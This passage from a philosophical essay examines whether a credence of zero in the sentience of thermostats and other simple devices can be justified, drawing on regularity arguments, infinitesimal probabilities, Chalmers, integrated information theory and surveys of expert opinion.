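Someone who accepts these odd results can keep regularity for the coin. On his blog, Pruss gives a different argument, which makes no assumption about which outcomes are equally likely. He lets the defender of regularity use any system of numbers for probabilities, however rich. Infinite sets come in different sizes, so for any such system there could be a set of mutually exclusive possibilities larger than the set of available values. He proves that at least one of those possibilities must then have probability zero.

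The proof supposes that every possibility has a positive probability and derives a contradiction. It puts the possibilities in some order and takes, for each one, the probability that the truth lies somewhere before it. Each step along the order adds a positive amount, so no two of these probabilities are the same. This requires at least as many probability values as possibilities, but there are fewer values than possibilities.

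Pruss's example of such a set is the possible numbers of "island universes", which are universes with no connection to each other in space or time. There might be one, two, or any larger number, including infinite numbers of any size. Pruss published the theorem in 2013 in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality*.

Alan Hájek had conjectured something like this. His lecture slides, *Staying Regular*, describe an arms race in which one side adds possibilities and the other adds numbers, and he says Pruss's result means that the side adding possibilities can always win. A defender of regularity could choose the numbers after seeing how many possibilities there are, but Hájek objects that this departs a long way from the standard theory, which settles on the numbers first. In *Cardinality Arguments*, Hofweber (2014) is more hopeful about hyperreal probabilities. He admits that nobody has yet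 settled how infinitely many of them should add up, but he thinks this calls for more technical work and sees no obstacle in principle.

### Whether the thermostat is like the dart

If any of these arguments succeeds, regularity is false as a universal rule. None of them shows that credence in thermostat sentience may be zero, let alone that it should be.

The dart and coin arguments show that every positive real number is too high. They rely on infinitely many lines that are equally easy to hit, or infinitely many independent tosses. "Thermostats are sentient" has only one alternative, that they aren't, and hardly anyone thinks the two are equally likely. A person can give sentience a credence of 10^-6 and its denial the remaining 0.999999. Someone might think 10^-6 is much too high, but they could not prove it by drawing narrower strips.

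Pruss's theorem applies even when the alternatives aren't equally likely, but it doesn't identify which possibilities have probability zero. If we apply it to complete descriptions of how the world might be, most of them may have probability zero. But thermostats are sentient in a vast number of these descriptions, and a claim can have a positive probability even if every exact way for it to be true has probability zero. For example, a dart thrown at random has a 50% chance of landing in the left half of the board, even though the probability of hitting any particular point there is zero.

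Some of the more detailed claims about thermostats do resemble the dart case. If a thermostat could feel discomfort of any strength between zero and some maximum, a person might reasonably give credence zero to its feeling discomfort of exactly 0.3712 on that scale. It doesn't follow that they should give credence zero to its feeling any discomfort at all.

A more interesting attempt assumes that a system is conscious if its complexity reaches some threshold. Suppose we measure complexity on a scale from 0 to 1, with the human brain at 1, and someone who has no idea where the threshold lies spreads their credence evenly along the scale. If a thermostat's complexity is 10^-6, their credence that the threshold is low enough to include thermostats is also 10^-6. It would be zero only if the thermostat's complexity were exactly 0, which seems wrong for a device with a sensor and a switch. Even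 then, a threshold of exactly 0 would mean that everything is conscious. Some philosophers hold that view, so it probably deserves some credence of its own, unlike an arbitrary point on the dartboard.

Even if there are infinitely many possible theories of consciousness, nobody has to give each one credence zero. If the theories form a list (first, second, third and so on), people can give all of them positive credences that shrink quickly enough along the list, perhaps favouring theories that are simpler or fit the evidence better. Equal credences would instead make the list a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, which many philosophers think makes no sense. Each ticket would have probability zero, and adding up a list of zeros gives zero, although some ticket must win. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, shows that a similar argument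 would also count against many other fair lotteries, including ones like the dart throw, so the argument may prove too much.

The infinite cases give some help to a person with credence zero in thermostat sentience, because critics can no longer say that credence zero in a possibility is always irrational. But the critics can fall back on a narrower principle, that credence zero in a possibility is rational only where every positive number would be too high. This principle allows credence zero for the dart but not for the thermostat.

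### An infinitesimal credence

The numbers that Lewis and Skyrms wanted for the dart might be useful for the thermostat too. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and suppose someone has credence ε that simple devices are sentient. They comply with regularity, since ε is greater than zero. In the earlier example of a trillion devices, each with a thousandth of the welfare of a human if it is sentient, the expected weight is

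10^12 × ε × 10^-3 = 10^9 × ε humans.

This total is still infinitesimal, smaller than a billionth of one human or any other fraction anyone could name. It would remain so if the number of devices were multiplied by another trillion, and only an infinite number of them could make it an ordinary amount. As with credence zero, possible suffering could break a tie between two thermostat designs but could never justify spending an extra cent.

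Infinitesimals also avoid some oddities of credence zero. On the usual definition, two claims are independent if the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. As Hájek points out, any claim with probability zero is then independent of itself, because 0 = 0 × 0. Someone with credence zero in thermostat sentience would have to treat the claim that thermostats are sentient as irrelevant to whether they are. An infinitesimal credence ε avoids this because ε ≠ ε². Infinitesimals also rank possible claims above contradictions on their own, whereas Easwaran and Hájek use conditional credences or sets of possibilities to do so. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, agrees that their proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but offers a counterexample to argue that they go wrong elsewhere.

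The main difficulty is that an infinitesimal credence is almost as hard to change as a credence of zero. Easwaran argues that if a claim has an infinitesimal credence, no ordinary evidence can make anyone confident in it. The reason is a simple limit on conditional credence:

P(H given E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a person has an infinitesimal credence ε in thermostat sentience and then learns of a very surprising experimental result, to which they had given a credence of one in a million. Their credence in thermostat sentience can rise to at most a million times ε, which is still infinitesimal. Only evidence to which they had given an infinitesimal credence could raise it to an appreciable level. This person complies with regularity, but they are as stubborn, in Lewis's sense, as someone who starts at zero, and they can learn no more than that person from a successful theory of consciousness.

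It is also hard to see what could justify such a low number. In the dart case, the strips give a reason for going below one in a thousand, one in a million, and every other positive fraction. Justifying ε for the thermostat would also require a reason for going below all of them, and ordinary evidence can't provide one. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 1% and then learns a hundred independent facts, each ten times more likely if thermostats feel nothing. Their credence falls to about 10^-102, which is still a positive real number, and more facts of this kind would only lower it by another finite factor.

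So the person's credence would have to be infinitesimal before the evidence, presumably because of a philosophical argument that thermostats cannot feel anything. But they could then have at most an infinitesimal doubt that the argument is sound. If they have even a one-in-a-billion doubt, and think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that thermostats are sentient if the argument fails, their credence should be at least 10^-18. Anyone who can honestly claim more confidence than that in a philosophical argument might as well claim to be certain of it.

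Easwaran doubts that anybody has infinitesimal credences in ordinary claims. If ε is an infinitesimal, so are 2ε and ε², and these are different degrees of belief if credences are hyperreal. But it is hard to imagine how a person with credence ε in thermostat sentience would differ from a person with credence ε². He thinks the hyperreals contain distinctions that don't exist among credences, although they may be useful as a mathematical tool. Vann McGee has shown that rounding hyperreal credences to the nearest real numbers gives a set of Popper's primitive conditional credences, with zeros where the infinitesimals were. Both approaches remove the trillion devices from any ordinary calculation, so the choice between them makes little practical difference.

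### Which kind of impossibility

Someone who wants to defend a credence of zero might do better to argue that thermostat sentience is impossible. Whether regularity then allows zero depends on the kind of impossibility.

Narrow logical impossibility is too strict a test for which claims may be given zero credence. Hájek gives the example "Clinton is the number 17". Logic doesn't rule this out, but anyone who understands it can tell that it is false without investigating Clinton, and a credence of zero seems rational. He adds that the axioms of probability are not truths of logic either, so a rule tied to narrow logical possibility would require people to give some credence to the axioms being false. A more sensible test is whether we could work out a priori, by thinking alone, that a claim is false. Philosophers sometimes call such claims logically impossible in a broader sense.

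Metaphysical impossibility is different again, because discovering it may take empirical work. According to many philosophers, water could not have been anything other than H2O. A clear liquid with another chemical structure might have filled the rivers, but it would not have been water. Chemists had to discover water's structure empirically and could not have worked it out by thinking alone. Consciousness may be similar. Perhaps pain just is a certain kind of process in a nervous system, and nothing without that process could have been in pain. A sentient thermostat would then be impossible in the same way as water without hydrogen, although nobody could tell just by thinking about it.

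Suppose that some theory of this sort is true but that nobody has established it yet. The versions of regularity then give different answers about thermostats:

| Version of regularity | It allows credence 0 only if | Does it allow 0 for thermostat sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical, in the narrow sense | the claim breaks the laws of logic | No |
| A priori | we could rule the claim out by thought alone | No |
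| Metaphysical | the claim could not have been true | Yes, for everyone |
| Epistemic | the person knows that the claim is false | Only for someone who knows this in some other way |
| Doxastic | the person is certain that the claim is false | Yes, for anyone who is certain |
| Tang's version | the person could not, a priori, give the claim credence 0 and be wrong | No |

The metaphysical version allows credence zero if the true theory implies that thermostats cannot be sentient, even though nobody in this situation knows that it does. A person would comply with the rule even if they had only guessed that thermostats feel nothing or read it in a horoscope. If the true theory instead implied that thermostats must be sentient, the rule would forbid credence zero and allow people to be certain of thermostat sentience, although they would have exactly the same evidence. Tang makes a similar complaint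 about water. He thinks most defenders of regularity would object to anyone being certain that water is H2O, since we had to find this out and our evidence could mislead us.

A claim can be impossible and still warrant some credence from a person who doesn't know that it is impossible. If the millionth decimal digit of pi isn't 7, then its being 7 is impossible in the strongest sense. Yet someone who hasn't looked it up should have a credence of about one in ten that it is 7. Similarly, a person might be sure that thermostat sentience is either necessary or impossible, and 99.9% confident that it is impossible. Their credence that thermostats are sentient should then be 0.1%, not zero.

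The doxastic version has the opposite problem, because it allows any certainty, however a person came by it. Tang worries that such rules may be empty. If a doxastic possibility is whatever is compatible with the claims to which a person gives credence 1, nobody can break the rule, because giving a claim credence zero removes it from the person's possibilities. Easwaran's version avoids this problem by distinguishing certainty from credence 1, but it still needs another principle to restrict what a person may be certain of. One candidate is that whatever is possible a priori must also be a live possibility for a rational person.

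That principle would be too strong. It is possible a priori that nobody like you ever existed, but it seems reasonable for you to be certain that you exist. Tang handles this case by reformulating the principle so that people should give a claim credence 1 only if it is a priori impossible for them to do so and be wrong. You can't be wrong in giving credence 1 to your own existence, because you have to exist to have credences. The rule also allows an all-knowing God to be certain of everything that is true. But it doesn't allow ordinary people to be certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, because they could be certain of that and mistaken.

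The thermostat case seems to be like the asteroid case. Credence zero that thermostats are sentient means credence 1 that they feel nothing, and being sure that a thermostat feels nothing doesn't prevent it from feeling something. Tang's rule therefore forbids credence zero here, even if a sentient thermostat is metaphysically impossible. Tang doesn't claim that anyone has to accept the rule, and he admits that it gives the wrong answer about the dart if credence zero is reasonable there. He suggests that a better theory might separate certainty from credence 1, as Easwaran does, and apply the rule only to certainty. The revised rule would forbid certainty that thermostats feel nothing, but it would not by itself forbid credence zero in their sentience. Someone who kept credence zero on these grounds would have to accept that thermostats might be sentient and explain why no positive credence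 is low enough, which brings back the difficulty about infinitesimals.

All this assumes that the concept of sentience leaves open whether a thermostat could have it. If "this thermostat is in pain" is more like "Clinton is the number 17", then both the a priori version and Tang's version allow credence zero.

### A hypothesis without sense

Ludwig Wittgenstein made almost exactly this comparison in *Philosophical Investigations*. He asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and responds, "One might as well ascribe it to a number!" He thinks a wriggling fly is different because its movements let us make sense of the idea that it is in pain. In section 281, he says more generally that we can describe something as having sensations, or as conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one.

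Wittgenstein also discusses a stove, a device somewhat like a thermostat. In passages collected in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2012), he considers someone who insists that a stove is in pain and explains that it has the same thing that person has when in pain. Wittgenstein compares this with saying that it is five o'clock on the sun and explaining that it is the same time there as it is here at five o'clock. We know how to tell the time on Earth, but the explanation doesn't give us a way to tell it on the sun. He allows that talk of a stove in pain may call up all sorts of images, but denies that it has any further use.

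On this view, "thermostats are sentient" may look like a hypothesis without being one. Wittgenstein might not have put it so bluntly. He asks whether it is false or nonsensical to say that a pot talks, and warns that the question isn't simple. He also accepts that children say their dolls are in pain, which he calls a secondary use of the word. But the view is worth considering, since many people first react to the idea of a suffering thermostat by thinking that they don't know what it would mean.

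If "thermostats are sentient" has no meaning, the right response is to have no credence in it at all, rather than a credence of zero. Having credence zero that thermostats are sentient means having credence 1 that they aren't, but adding "not" to a meaningless sentence doesn't make it true. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to say that it is five o'clock on the sun shouldn't conclude that it is some other time there. Likewise, "thermostats feel nothing" would describe a thermostat's inner life as blank, and on this view it makes no sense to describe a thermostat's inner life at all.

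Hájek treats missing credences as a separate way of violating regularity, alongside credence zero. His examples include sets of points on the dartboard that are too irregular to be assigned a probability, and a person's own free choices, which some philosophers think one can't predict while making them. In these cases, a real possibility lacks a credence. If talk of sentient thermostats is meaningless, there is no possibility to assign a credence to, so a person without one hasn't violated regularity in either way. They would also leave the trillion devices out of their moral calculations, since on their view there is no intelligible chance of suffering to multiply by the number of devices.

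This result depends on being certain that Wittgenstein's remark is correct, at least as applied to thermostats. Plenty of philosophers think it isn't. They would say that we know from our own case what pain is, and that we can wonder whether something very unlike us has it, even if we have no way to find out. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance that these philosophers are right and the sentence has a meaning. If it does, they think there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that it is true. Their credence that it is both meaningful and true should be

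0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. That was the original credence in the example of the trillion devices, so the total again comes to 1,000 humans.

A defender of the view might reply that this sum leaves out the other 99%, the case in which the sentence is meaningless. In that case the person has no credence in it, and a number can't be averaged with a missing number. Hájek's discussion of missing chances suggests something like this, since he thinks that someone who supposes a claim has no objective chance may reasonably have no credence in it. But the reply works only for the sentence "thermostats are sentient" taken by itself. The claim that this sentence is meaningful and true is about the sentence, so it is false, not meaningless, if the sentence is meaningless. That claim therefore has an ordinary credence, and if it is true, thermostats are sentient and their interests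 matter as much as anyone feared.

The defender could also say that probabilities don't apply to Wittgenstein's remark, because it is about how we use words and not about what the world contains. In a passage in Hauptli's notes, Wittgenstein denies that "a machine can't think" is an empirical statement. But people can be wrong about things that aren't empirical, as they often are in long division, and it makes sense to be 99% confident of an unchecked answer. To keep thermostats out of the calculation altogether, a person would need to be certain of a disputed view about language, which doesn't seem any easier to justify than being certain that thermostats feel nothing.

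## What theories of consciousness and expert opinion imply for simple devices

Even if regularity is true, it rules out only a credence of zero. Credences of 10^-6 and 10^-100 in thermostat sentience would both satisfy it, but the first would give the earlier example's trillion devices the weight of 1,000 humans, while the second would give them a weight too small to matter. Choosing between such credences requires evidence from theories of consciousness and from the people who study them.

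### Chalmers on thermostats

The philosopher David Chalmers has made the best-known case for taking conscious thermostats seriously, though he began half in jest. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had offered very simple connectionist networks (linked units that work a little like neurons) as models of conscious experience. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why Lloyd had not considered an even simpler system. If five units are enough for a model of consciousness, one unit should be instructive too, and a thermostat does roughly what one unit does when it takes an input, transforms it and produces an output.

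Chalmers went through the usual candidates for what experience requires. He thought being able to report an experience was too strict a test, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences. Being able to think about one's own experiences seems to matter for self-reflection, but not for seeing the edges of one's visual field. Life needs complexity for adaptation and reproduction, but nobody has identified what complexity would do for experience. Judging by processes such as human colour vision, the essential feature seems to be that a system makes certain distinctions and uses them to control its behaviour. A thermostat does that, so Chalmers thought it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

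This process of elimination shows only that nobody has found a further requirement for consciousness, and one may still exist. Chalmers himself said that models of this kind don't explain why any processing comes with experience. Until that is explained for the brain, nobody can identify what a thermostat lacks, if anything, or show that it has everything consciousness requires.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers considered the idea that experience accompanies all information. In his sense, a system carries information whenever it is in one of several possible states that have different effects. His example is a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. If the idea is right, each state comes with a different experience. He thought these experiences would be even simpler than a visual field that is entirely black, white or grey.

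His main reason for taking this seriously was that it is hard to say where experience would stop as systems get simpler. He saw little reason to doubt that dogs and mice are conscious. Fish and slugs make fewer perceptual distinctions than mice, so their experiences are presumably simpler, but he thought it would be strange for experience to vanish while fairly rich perception remained. If experience gets simpler as perception does, the simplest experience should belong to something with the simplest perception, such as a thermostat. He also found it odd that a system with n parts could have no experience while one with n + 1 parts had some. And if experience is a fundamental property, he thought it more natural for it to be widespread, as other fundamental properties are.

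Nature contains sharp thresholds, which weakens the point about n + 1 parts. Adding a little uranium to a lump just below the critical mass allows it to sustain a chain reaction, yet the exact mass seems arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the physics. Consciousness may have a threshold of this kind, and thermostats may be far below it.

Slugs, unlike thermostats, are also alive, which gives a natural place to draw a line between them. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, which discusses Chalmers's thermostat, defends the view that consciousness is an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living. On that view, most non-living things are poor candidates for consciousness. Chalmers could not see why being alive should matter in principle, and he had argued earlier in his book that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. But that argument gives little support to the claim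 that a thermostat is conscious, because a thermostat isn't organised like a brain.

Chalmers warned that the ideas in this chapter were the ones in the book most likely to be entirely wrong. He allowed that only some information might come with experience, such as information that the system amplifies until it has large effects. He suspected that thermostats would still qualify under the right restriction, but he wasn't sure. He also allowed that they might have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar ingredients of experience that are not themselves experiences. He called the question of whether experience is everywhere very much open, and was much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical facts.

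Chalmers's argument also does not establish sentience, since nothing in it implies that these experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. A thermostat's switching on the heating does not show that it feels something like our discomfort when we are cold, because it would do exactly the same if the cold felt pleasant, or like nothing. The case for sentience is no stronger for a bare processor. Chalmers thinks that any experience associated with a compact-disc player would probably be no more than a "flat" structure of bits.

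### Feedback, representation and the mainstream theories

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has more definite implications for simple devices. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that can't be reduced to what the parts do separately. Tononi measures this with a quantity called phi, which is roughly how much difference it makes to cut the system in two in whichever way disrupts it least. Phi is zero for a chain of any length in which effects run only one way, but it can be positive for just two parts that affect each other. In 2014 Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi described a light detector with a feedback loop that would be minimally conscious on the theory.

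Whether a thermostat qualifies may therefore depend on its wiring. In a basic mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. The switch affects the strip only through the boiler and the air in the room, so the loop runs outside the device. But many older thermostats also contain a tiny heater that warms the strip while the boiler is on, to stop the room from overheating. In these, the switch affects the strip within the device. The answer also depends on how one divides the device into parts, so a theory that gives exact numbers may still leave us unsure about a particular thermostat.

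A processor has vastly more parts than a two-part feedback circuit, but its phi as a whole may be very low, because its components connect to few others and much of the influence runs one way. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that a conventional computer would experience next to nothing even while simulating a human brain, because on their theory consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware, not on the program. A two-part feedback circuit could therefore be conscious as a whole even if a processor is not. But processors contain enormous numbers of small feedback circuits. For example, a common kind of memory cell stores a bit in two components that each keep the other in its current state. If every such cell had a trace of experience, we would have to count each cell, rather than each chip, as a conscious system, and one chip can contain hundreds of millions of cells.

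According to *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory may attribute consciousness to machines more readily than its best-known rivals, because it implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. This is compatible with Tononi and Koch's conclusion if the experience is very slight or belongs to small circuits inside the machine. Critics doubt that there is anything to measure. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette objects that information in the sense of knowledge doesn't come in bits, and that dreaming, being awake and being self-conscious differ in kind rather than in degree.

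Representational theories explain experience as a certain way of representing the world. The curve of a thermostat's strip varies reliably with the temperature, so on a very undemanding version of these theories, the strip represents the temperature and the thermostat experiences it. Leading representationalists require more. Fred Dretske thought that our senses get their functions from evolution, while a thermostat gets its function from its designers, and that experiences supply information to a system that can form beliefs. Michael Tye similarly required that a representation be ready to influence beliefs and desires, which a thermostat doesn't have.

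One can also doubt that the thermostat's strip represents anything, or accept that it does but deny that this makes it conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, raise both doubts about evidence that animals weigh costs and benefits. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, and they think it plausibly does so without consciousness. If so, a thermostat can surely register a temperature without consciousness too.

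Most of the leading scientific theories of consciousness exclude simple devices on any natural reading. In global workspace theory, a system is conscious when it makes selected information available to many specialised processes, and a thermostat has no such processes. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. Attention schema theory requires a system to model its own attention, and a thermostat has no attention to model. Recurrent processing theories require feedback that gradually refines a perceptual representation, whereas the only feedback in a thermostat is the heater warming its metal strip.

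These verdicts depend on reading the requirements strictly. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, note that every theory's requirements can be met in fairly trivial ways. They also note that researchers developed most of the theories to explain human consciousness, so it is unclear how strictly the theories apply to anything else. For example, a tiny network could "broadcast" one signal to two other units. Most proponents of global workspace theory would say this doesn't count, but would be relying on a judgment about what the theory was for.

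### Adding up over theories

A person who doesn't know which theory is true can still work out a credence by the law of total probability. If T1, T2 and so on are the rival theories, exactly one of which is true, and S is the claim that simple devices are sentient, then

P(S) = P(T1) × P(S given T1) + P(T2) × P(S given T2) + …

Suppose that a person gives a credence of 0.1% to a theory on which thermostats have experiences. If it is true, they think there is a 0.1% chance that those experiences feel good or bad. This theory alone contributes

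0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, the same credence as in the example of the trillion devices. A person can therefore be 99.9% sure that thermostats have no experience, and 99.9% sure that any experience they had would be neutral, and still have a credence high enough to cause trouble.

With several groups of theories, the sum might look like this. The figures are again invented, and the groups do not overlap.

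| If experience occurs | Credence | Chance that thermostats have it | Chance that it feels good or bad | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wherever there is information | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 10^-6 |
| in suitable feedback circuits, however small | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10^-6 |
| on a basis nobody has thought of yet | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10^-8 |
| only in complex or living things | 97.9% | 0% | – | 0 |

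The total is slightly above two in a million. The last row contributes nothing, although it represents nearly all of the person's credence. Raising that credence to 99.9% would shrink the other rows' contributions but not eliminate them. The total is zero only if every row contains a zero. In the first row, the person could be certain that the theory is false or that a thermostat's experience would not feel good or bad. The column between those two can't be zero, because the theory implies that thermostats have experience.

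The most direct way to reach zero is through the column about good and bad feelings. Someone who was certain that pleasure and pain require more than any simple device has, whichever theory of consciousness is true, could put a zero in every row of that column. This claim is narrower than the claim that thermostats have no experience at all, so it may be easier to defend. Someone who was certain of John Searle's view that thermostats obviously have no minds would also put zeros throughout the table. The metaphysical impossibility of thermostat sentience would lead to zeros only if the person knew of it.

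The total depends almost entirely on guesses. Nobody has measured the chance that a thermostat's experience, if it had one, would be pleasant or unpleasant. A person who put that chance at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would lower the total to about two in a trillion, and the trillion devices would then count for about two thousandths as much as one human. The theories give some support to a positive credence, but hardly any to the specific figure of one in a million.

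The proposed requirements for consciousness that a thermostat fails to meet, such as a global workspace and a living body, are not independent, because all of them are wrong if experience is everywhere. Suppose a person is 90% sure of each of ten such requirements. If these credences were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.1^10, or 10^-10. But a person who gives 0.1% credence to the theory that experience is everywhere must give at least 0.1% to all ten being wrong, so they cannot consistently accept the figure of 10^-10.

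### When the argument might be wrong

Someone might have a proof that thermostats aren't sentient that doesn't depend on any particular theory of consciousness. As with the argument for an infinitesimal credence, any doubt about the proof limits what it can establish. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, makes the general point about tiny estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. If an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, most of the remaining risk may come from the possible flaw.

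Let A be the claim that the proof about thermostats is sound. Then

P(S) = P(A) × P(S given A) + P(not A) × P(S given not A).

A sound proof leaves no chance of sentience, so the first product is zero. The credence that remains is the chance that the proof is flawed multiplied by the chance of sentience if it is. Suppose a person had a credence of 10^-6 before seeing the proof, would return to that number on finding a flaw, and is 99.9% confident that there isn't one. Their credence should now be

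0.001 × 10^-6 = 10^-9.

The proof reduces the weight of the trillion devices from that of 1,000 humans to that of one. Additional proofs would reduce it further only to the extent that they could fail independently, and proofs about thermostats would probably share assumptions about what sentience is.

The chance of a flaw in a proof that thermostats aren't sentient doesn't guarantee a minimum probability that they are, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. For example, a child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a wrong method. Finding the mistake shouldn't make anyone less confident that 16/64 equals 1/4. How far a flaw should raise a person's credence in thermostat sentience depends on what they would believe without the proof. If their credence would be zero without it, the possibility of a flaw doesn't raise that credence.

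So the possibility that the proof is wrong sets a floor only for someone who would have some credence in thermostat sentience if the proof failed. That person cannot use the proof to lower their credence to zero unless they are certain that it works. The floor may also be extremely low, since the formula allows the second product to be 10^-30.

### What experts think

The theories leave so much to guesswork that the opinions of people who have thought about them might help. No well-known survey asks about thermostats. The closest may be the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which David Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 academic philosophers. It asked which groups have some conscious members, though only some of the philosophers answered that question. About 89% of those who did accepted or leaned towards accepting that some cats are conscious, compared with 65% for fish, 35% for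 flies, 24% for worms, 7% for plants, 3% for current AI systems and 2% for particles. About 82% rejected or leaned against consciousness in current AI systems.

In the PhilPapers survey, a philosopher who thought that the most sophisticated AI system of 2020 was conscious could answer yes for AI systems and still think that thermostats feel nothing. A panpsychist could also think that particles have experiences and thermostats don't, even though particles are simpler. *Everything and nothing is conscious* makes a similar point with spin, since an object can consist of spinning particles without spinning itself. In response to a separate question, between 7% and 8% of respondents accepted or leaned towards panpsychism, several times as many as thought particles conscious.

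The survey also measured how many philosophers accept a claim, not how confident each of them is. If 3% accept a claim, it doesn't follow that anyone has a credence of 3% in it. The 82% who rejected consciousness in current AI systems could include people with a credence of 20% and people with a credence of zero, and the survey couldn't distinguish them. This question also didn't ask about good or bad feelings.

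A more recent survey did ask for probabilities, but about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI and digital minds. Among the 66 who said how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, the median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%.

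We can learn very little about thermostats from this. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, and many of them reasoned that experience depends on how a system functions, not what it is made of. A person can believe that and still be confident that thermostats function in the wrong way. Caviola and Saad also told participants to consider only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. They wanted to avoid complications from disagreement about large populations of minds that each have a low but nonzero capacity, and a trillion thermostats would be such a population.

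The sample probably leans towards people who find digital minds plausible or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Still, the high median suggests that few participants were certain that no computer system could have experiences. If nearly all informed people were certain of that, their agreement would be a reason to give a processor zero. Without that agreement, anyone who gives the processor zero needs a reason that applies to simple machines in particular.

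### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, built the Digital Consciousness Model to estimate systematically how likely a system is to be conscious. The model covers 13 "stances", which include global workspace theory and integrated information theory but also informal views, such as that consciousness goes with seeming like a person. It uses 206 fairly specific indicators, such as being carbon-based or solving visual puzzles, as evidence about 20 broader features, such as intelligence and self-modelling. How strongly each feature counts for or against consciousness depends on the stance. For every stance, the model starts with a prior probability of one in six that the system is conscious and updates it by Bayes' theorem. It then averages the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that a small group of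 experts found more plausible.

The simplest system Shiller and colleagues tested was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords in what a user typed and replied from fixed scripts. They filled in ELIZA's indicators themselves because they considered the answers uncontroversial. The resulting probability that ELIZA is conscious was 0.6%, and it was no higher than 3% under any stance. The probability was 8% for large language models from 2024, 49% for chickens and 85% for humans.

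Shiller and colleagues don't endorse their final probabilities, including the 0.6% for ELIZA, which would be a very high credence for such a system if taken at face value. These probabilities depend heavily on the prior, and they chose one in six partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. They put more trust in how far the evidence moves the prior. For ELIZA, the odds fell from one to five to about one to 166, a factor of about 33. (They report a factor of about 20, which would fit a final probability rounded up to 1%.) Someone who started at one in a million would end at about three in a hundred million after the same evidence.

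A factor of 33 is surprisingly small for a program that matches keywords. It suggests that most people's confidence that ELIZA felt nothing is based on something other than the model's evidence. It may also reflect how the model works. The model leaves a 15% chance that humans aren't conscious, because it leaves out what we know from our own experience and because some of the stances have few good indicators. A method that leaves this much doubt about humans won't produce a probability close to zero for anything if it starts from one in six.

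ELIZA's result also doesn't carry over directly to a thermostat. A thermostat can't hold a conversation, so it should score lower than ELIZA on seeming like a person. But it might score slightly higher than a chatbot with no sensors on the stance that ties consciousness to controlling a body through perceptual feedback. The 13 stances leave out panpsychism, which contributed half of the total in the table above. And the model estimates the probability of consciousness, so anyone who wants a credence in sentience has to multiply that by another guess, the probability that a thermostat is sentient if it is conscious.

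### Where the positive numbers come from

All of these calculations start with a positive number. The sum over theories needed a credence in a theory on which thermostats are sentient, the possible flaw in a proof needed a credence to fall back on, and the Digital Consciousness Model needed a prior. A critic can fairly object that this assumes what it was supposed to show. The law of total probability only requires a person's credences to be consistent with each other, and they can be consistent when all the relevant ones are zero. If someone is certain that every theory on which thermostats are sentient is false, these calculations give them no reason to change their mind.

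The best reply points to the people who disagree. Chalmers knows the arguments as well as anyone, and he thinks the question is open. Suppose a person allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that philosophers like him judge the matter better than they do, and that better judgment would mean a credence of 10% in a theory that includes thermostats. Their own credence in such a theory should be at least

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

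If there is a 0.1% chance that the experience feels good or bad, the credence in sentience is at least 10^-7. This reply also starts from a positive probability, but that probability concerns how reliable people are, and hardly anyone would claim that informed critics have no chance of being right.

How much chance they deserve is harder to say. Some of the 2% of philosophers who thought particles conscious may have answered carelessly, since about 5% of respondents in the same survey didn't accept that adult humans are conscious. But a similar share accepted eliminativism, on which consciousness in the usual sense doesn't exist, so many of the 5% may have meant what they said. Small minorities in philosophy often have arguments for their views, so those views are not just noise.

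One could also exclude some views as too speculative to count. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch puts the view that all living things are conscious outside the "zone of reasonable disagreement". They ask why theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain aren't speculative too. Birch was setting out a framework for public policy, where a government can't respond to every theory. A government can leave a theory out of a policy discussion without being certain that it is false, so Birch's exclusion doesn't justify a credence of zero.

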